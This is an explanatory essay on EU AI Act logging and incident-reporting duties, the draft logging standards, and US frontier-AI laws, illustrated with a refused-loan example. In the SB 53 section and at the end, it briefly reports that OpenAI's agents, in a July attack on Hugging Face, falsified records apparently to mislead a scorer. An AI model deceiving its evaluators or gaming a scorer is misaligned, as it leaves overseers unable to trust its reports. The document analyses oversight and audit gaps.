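The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, according to Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*. It can send an incomplete report first. A discriminatory credit model could still go unreported for years, because each applicant sees only their own refusal and the provider may not notice the pattern.

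A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider. If the deployer can't reach the provider, for example because the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the reporting duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, under the European Commission's *Article 73*.

The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence for a replay. It is less clear whether the rule covers an ordinary repair, such as the software replacement at OpenAI that erased its agents' early messages.

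The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. It published a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September (European Commission's *AI Act* notice, 2025). The template provides a small shared schema for incident reports, but not for the logs behind them. The draft also leaves out the separate duty of providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office (Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*).

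### The postponed dates

The logging rule was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months, partly because companies didn't yet have the standards they needed to comply (European Commission). The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline, and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). It changed the dates but not the text of Article 12.

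| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
| Logging and retention for uses the Act lists, such as credit, hiring and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The first date comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. On paper, providers must report incidents 16 months before they must build the logs used to explain them. But the early date may have little effect, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk are also postponed. A provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until December 2027.

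If a private lender starts using a model before December 2027, the logging rule applies only once the model's design changes significantly. It is unclear whether yearly retraining, which Rotterdam did with its welfare model, would count as such a change, and lenders with old models have a reason to say that it doesn't.

### How a voluntary standard gets legal force

Article 12 sets a goal, and a harmonised standard describes one way to reach it. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standard, and their joint committee on AI drafts it. National standards bodies in 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, can comment during a public enquiry. After revision and approval, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission then decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

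The citation gives the standard its legal effect. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider can instead design its own logging, but must then show that the design satisfies Article 12.

ISO and IEC write international standards. To avoid duplication, CEN builds on them under a 1991 agreement. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard on AI logging provides the technical foundation, and the European one links it to the AI Act through an annex that matches its clauses to the law.

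### Two drafts on logging

The international draft is ISO/IEC 24970, and its European counterpart is prEN 18229-1. Free previews show their opening clauses and contents lists.

| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Logging in AI systems generally | Logging by organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, organised around Article 12 |
| Events | Errors, unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes; attacks, bias and model drift found by automated monitoring; human oversight | Signs of hazards; possible substantial modifications; events for monitoring by providers and deployers; extra rules for remote biometric identification |
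| Link to risk | Risk determines which events to detect and log | The nature of each hazard determines how traceable the system must be |
| Record format | An optional example | None apparent in the contents list |
| Stage in June 2026 | Final draft | Public enquiry, open since 28 May |
| Planned European publication | 14 June 2027 | 30 May 2027 |

Neither seems to have become a finished European standard by December 2026. In November, the German standards body (DIN's *Artificial intelligence*) and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* both still listed the European version of the first as a final draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* still listed the second as a draft in September. If CEN meets its planned dates, providers of credit models will have about six months between publication and the start of the logging rule. The schedule has slipped before, as prEN 18229-1 went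 to public enquiry more than 15 months after its listed due date of February 2025.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft, includes some or all of the content of ISO/IEC 24970 in its own requirements. It does the same with draft standards on risk management and quality management, so a provider that wants the presumption may need all four documents.

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a preview of an earlier version of ISO/IEC 24970, lists five parts that a log entry "can" include: a timestamp, the source, a code for the type of event, the content, and the event's severity. Entries "should" have timestamps in an international date format. In a standard, "can" marks a possibility, "should" a recommendation and "shall" a requirement.

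The technical documentation has stricter rules. Where applicable, it "shall" explain how the organisation chose the events to log, justify the limits it set for privacy or storage, and describe the structure of its log data. Investigators should therefore get a description of each company's schema, which would help them write a converter, though they wouldn't get a common schema.

The European draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is the first level of reconstruction, the account, and it doesn't require a replay. The definition omits the person affected.

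Two other details in the draft could help investigators. It counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, so a provider could log that nobody carried out a required human review. If the harm from a hazard is irreversible, the provider must also keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its source, which could take much longer than six months. A refused loan may not qualify as irreversible harm, because another lender might approve the same applicant a month later.

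The free preview of the European draft ends partway through that table. The paid text contains the rules on which events to log, how to store and protect the logs, and what biometric systems must record. The paid part of the international draft includes the required information, the rules on access and the example format.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association that also sells advice on the subject, describes some of the clauses of the international draft that are behind a paywall. The draft requires logs to record error codes and messages, how serious each error was, and how the system responded, such as by retrying or alerting a person. Outsiders may receive logs if they have permission and can keep them secure. VDE confirms that the draft imposes no fixed schema. The focus on errors suits engineers, but such a log would not have caught any error by the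 Finnish scoring service.

### One refused loan, two compliant logs

In the earlier example, a model gave an applicant 0.74, above the cut-off of 0.70, and an underwriter refused her. Suppose a software company supplied the model and must now design its logging. The appliedAI Institute suggests that a provider define the system's purpose, list the situations that could cause harm or amount to a substantial modification, and decide for each one what to record. The provider might choose these events:

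| Situation | Event to log | Purpose under Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats one group worse | Approval rates by group, once a month | Identifying risk |
| An applicant differs from everyone in the training data | A warning that the input is out of range | Identifying risk |
| Someone changes the model or the cut-off | Old and new version, with the time | Identifying a substantial modification |
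| Scores become less accurate | Loans that went unpaid, by score | Monitoring by the provider |
| An underwriter departs from the recommendation | The recommendation, the final decision and the reason | Monitoring by the deployer |

The list is sensible, and its last event would show that a person refused the applicant. But it leaves out her income and her score, so nobody could replay the decision. The provider could cite privacy as the reason for leaving them out. Another provider might log every input because it considers a wrong score for one person a hazard in itself. Both could document their reasoning and claim to comply.

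Even if two lenders both log overrides, an investigator might not be able to compare their override rates. Suppose each handles 1,000 applications, and underwriters at each refuse 30 applicants the model recommended and approve 20 it rejected. The first lender counts all 50 decisions as overrides. The second counts only the refusals and records the approvals as ordinary decisions. The investigator would calculate an override rate of 5 percent for the first lender and 3 percent for the second, although their underwriters overrode the model equally often.

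### Letting providers choose or fixing the fields

The international draft argues in its introduction that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and that this changes with the system's users and surroundings. It adds that logging costs money and can slow a system down. A fixed list of what to log would also become outdated. If the EU had written one in 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, it would probably have had no field for an AI agent's tool calls. A list broad enough for every high-risk system would require some companies to collect personal data they don't need.

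This approach is weak because the provider has to predict the harm. OpenAI's pre-launch tests of the GPT-4o update didn't measure flattery, and a log designed around the same list of risks might have missed the problem too. Under the European draft, providers should keep reassessing which events to log, but adding a field doesn't recover data missing from earlier records. The provider also has a stake in what gets logged, since it pays for the storage and might face a claim based on the log.

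The law already requires fixed fields in some cases. Article 12 lists the minimum that remote biometric identification systems must log, and the UN's rule for lane-keeping cars specifies every event that must be recorded. A fixed minimum wouldn't stop a provider from logging more.

The case for fixed fields seems stronger for credit scoring, because decisions are similar from one lender to the next, the inputs take up little space, and regulators know from past cases which fields they need. The drafters' argument is stronger for general-purpose agents, because the same software may book a flight one day and edit a company's accounts the next.

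### American laws on the largest developers

California and New York have laws that regulate AI developers rather than particular uses of AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use outside assessors. The law doesn't require an independent audit.

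Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reporting form must have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. These required fields do not include a transcript, a model version or a hash.

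The July attack on Hugging Face may not qualify. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did falsify records, though apparently to mislead a scorer. If the attack did qualify, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after linking its agents to the intrusion.

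New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither law sets a format for the logs a company would use to write its report.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers gain a legal defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a public register and giving people a way to report misconduct. The register could show who is allowed to audit, but not what records an auditor should expect.

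On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". If a company and its auditor disagreed about access to transcripts, the auditor would have little to rely on besides their contract.

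### Gaps between the laws

These laws divide AI systems in different ways, so the cases described earlier fall under different rules or none.

| System | EU logging rule | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Yes, from December 2027 for new systems | No |
| Welfare fraud score | Probably; older systems by August 2030 | No |
| Lane-keeping car | No, vehicle law applies instead | No |
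| Agents in OpenAI's internal tests | Probably not | The developer is covered, but the incident may not be |

A company that operates in both the EU and the US could end up with one set of records for high-risk uses and another for powerful models, with no common identifier linking them. The amended AI Act could also make logging requirements differ within the EU, because the Commission can limit the logging rule where existing product law offers equal or better protection. It must specify those cases by August 2027.

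### Trade secrets and paid standards

Trade secrets limit regulators less than they limit everyone else. EU authorities can obtain logs and sometimes source code, but they must protect confidential information. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe the removals as fully as they can and keep the full version for five years. A court or regulator may eventually see the full version, but a researcher comparing two companies probably won't.

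The standards also cost money. The drafts start at €90.50 for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and €105.20 for DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), or about €196 for both. That is a trivial expense for a bank, but it could matter to a refused applicant who wants to know what her lender should have logged. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about toy safety, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones at issue. The ruling helps only with standards that have become harmonised, so people who want to influence a draft may still have to pay to read it.

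### Who writes the rules and who pays the auditor

Companies have an advantage in drafting because they can pay staff to attend technical meetings for years. The engineers who build logging systems often work for them, so excluding industry would produce worse standards. But these companies will also have to follow the standards, and they benefit if they can choose which events to log. Trade unions try to follow the process through publications such as ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The EU-funded project StandICT.eu supports individual experts and lists at least five involved in the European logging draft. Its support helps with the cost of taking part, but a handful of grants can't match the resources of a large company's standards department.

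Under the AI Act, the provider of a credit model can check its own compliance, so no outsider has to review the logging before the model goes on sale. Some systems supervised by the AI Office do need an outside check. The Commission assigns this work to an approved testing body, which the provider pays directly. That payment could give the body a reason to be lenient, but the provider can't simply hire a more lenient one, and the Commission can withdraw the work from a body that does it badly.

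The investigation of the July attack had a different weakness, because METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI for access. Paying the auditors from public funds wouldn't have been enough to solve this, since they would also have needed the power to demand records that OpenAI hadn't offered. The AI Office has that power over the systems it supervises, but a private auditor has it only if a law or contract provides it.
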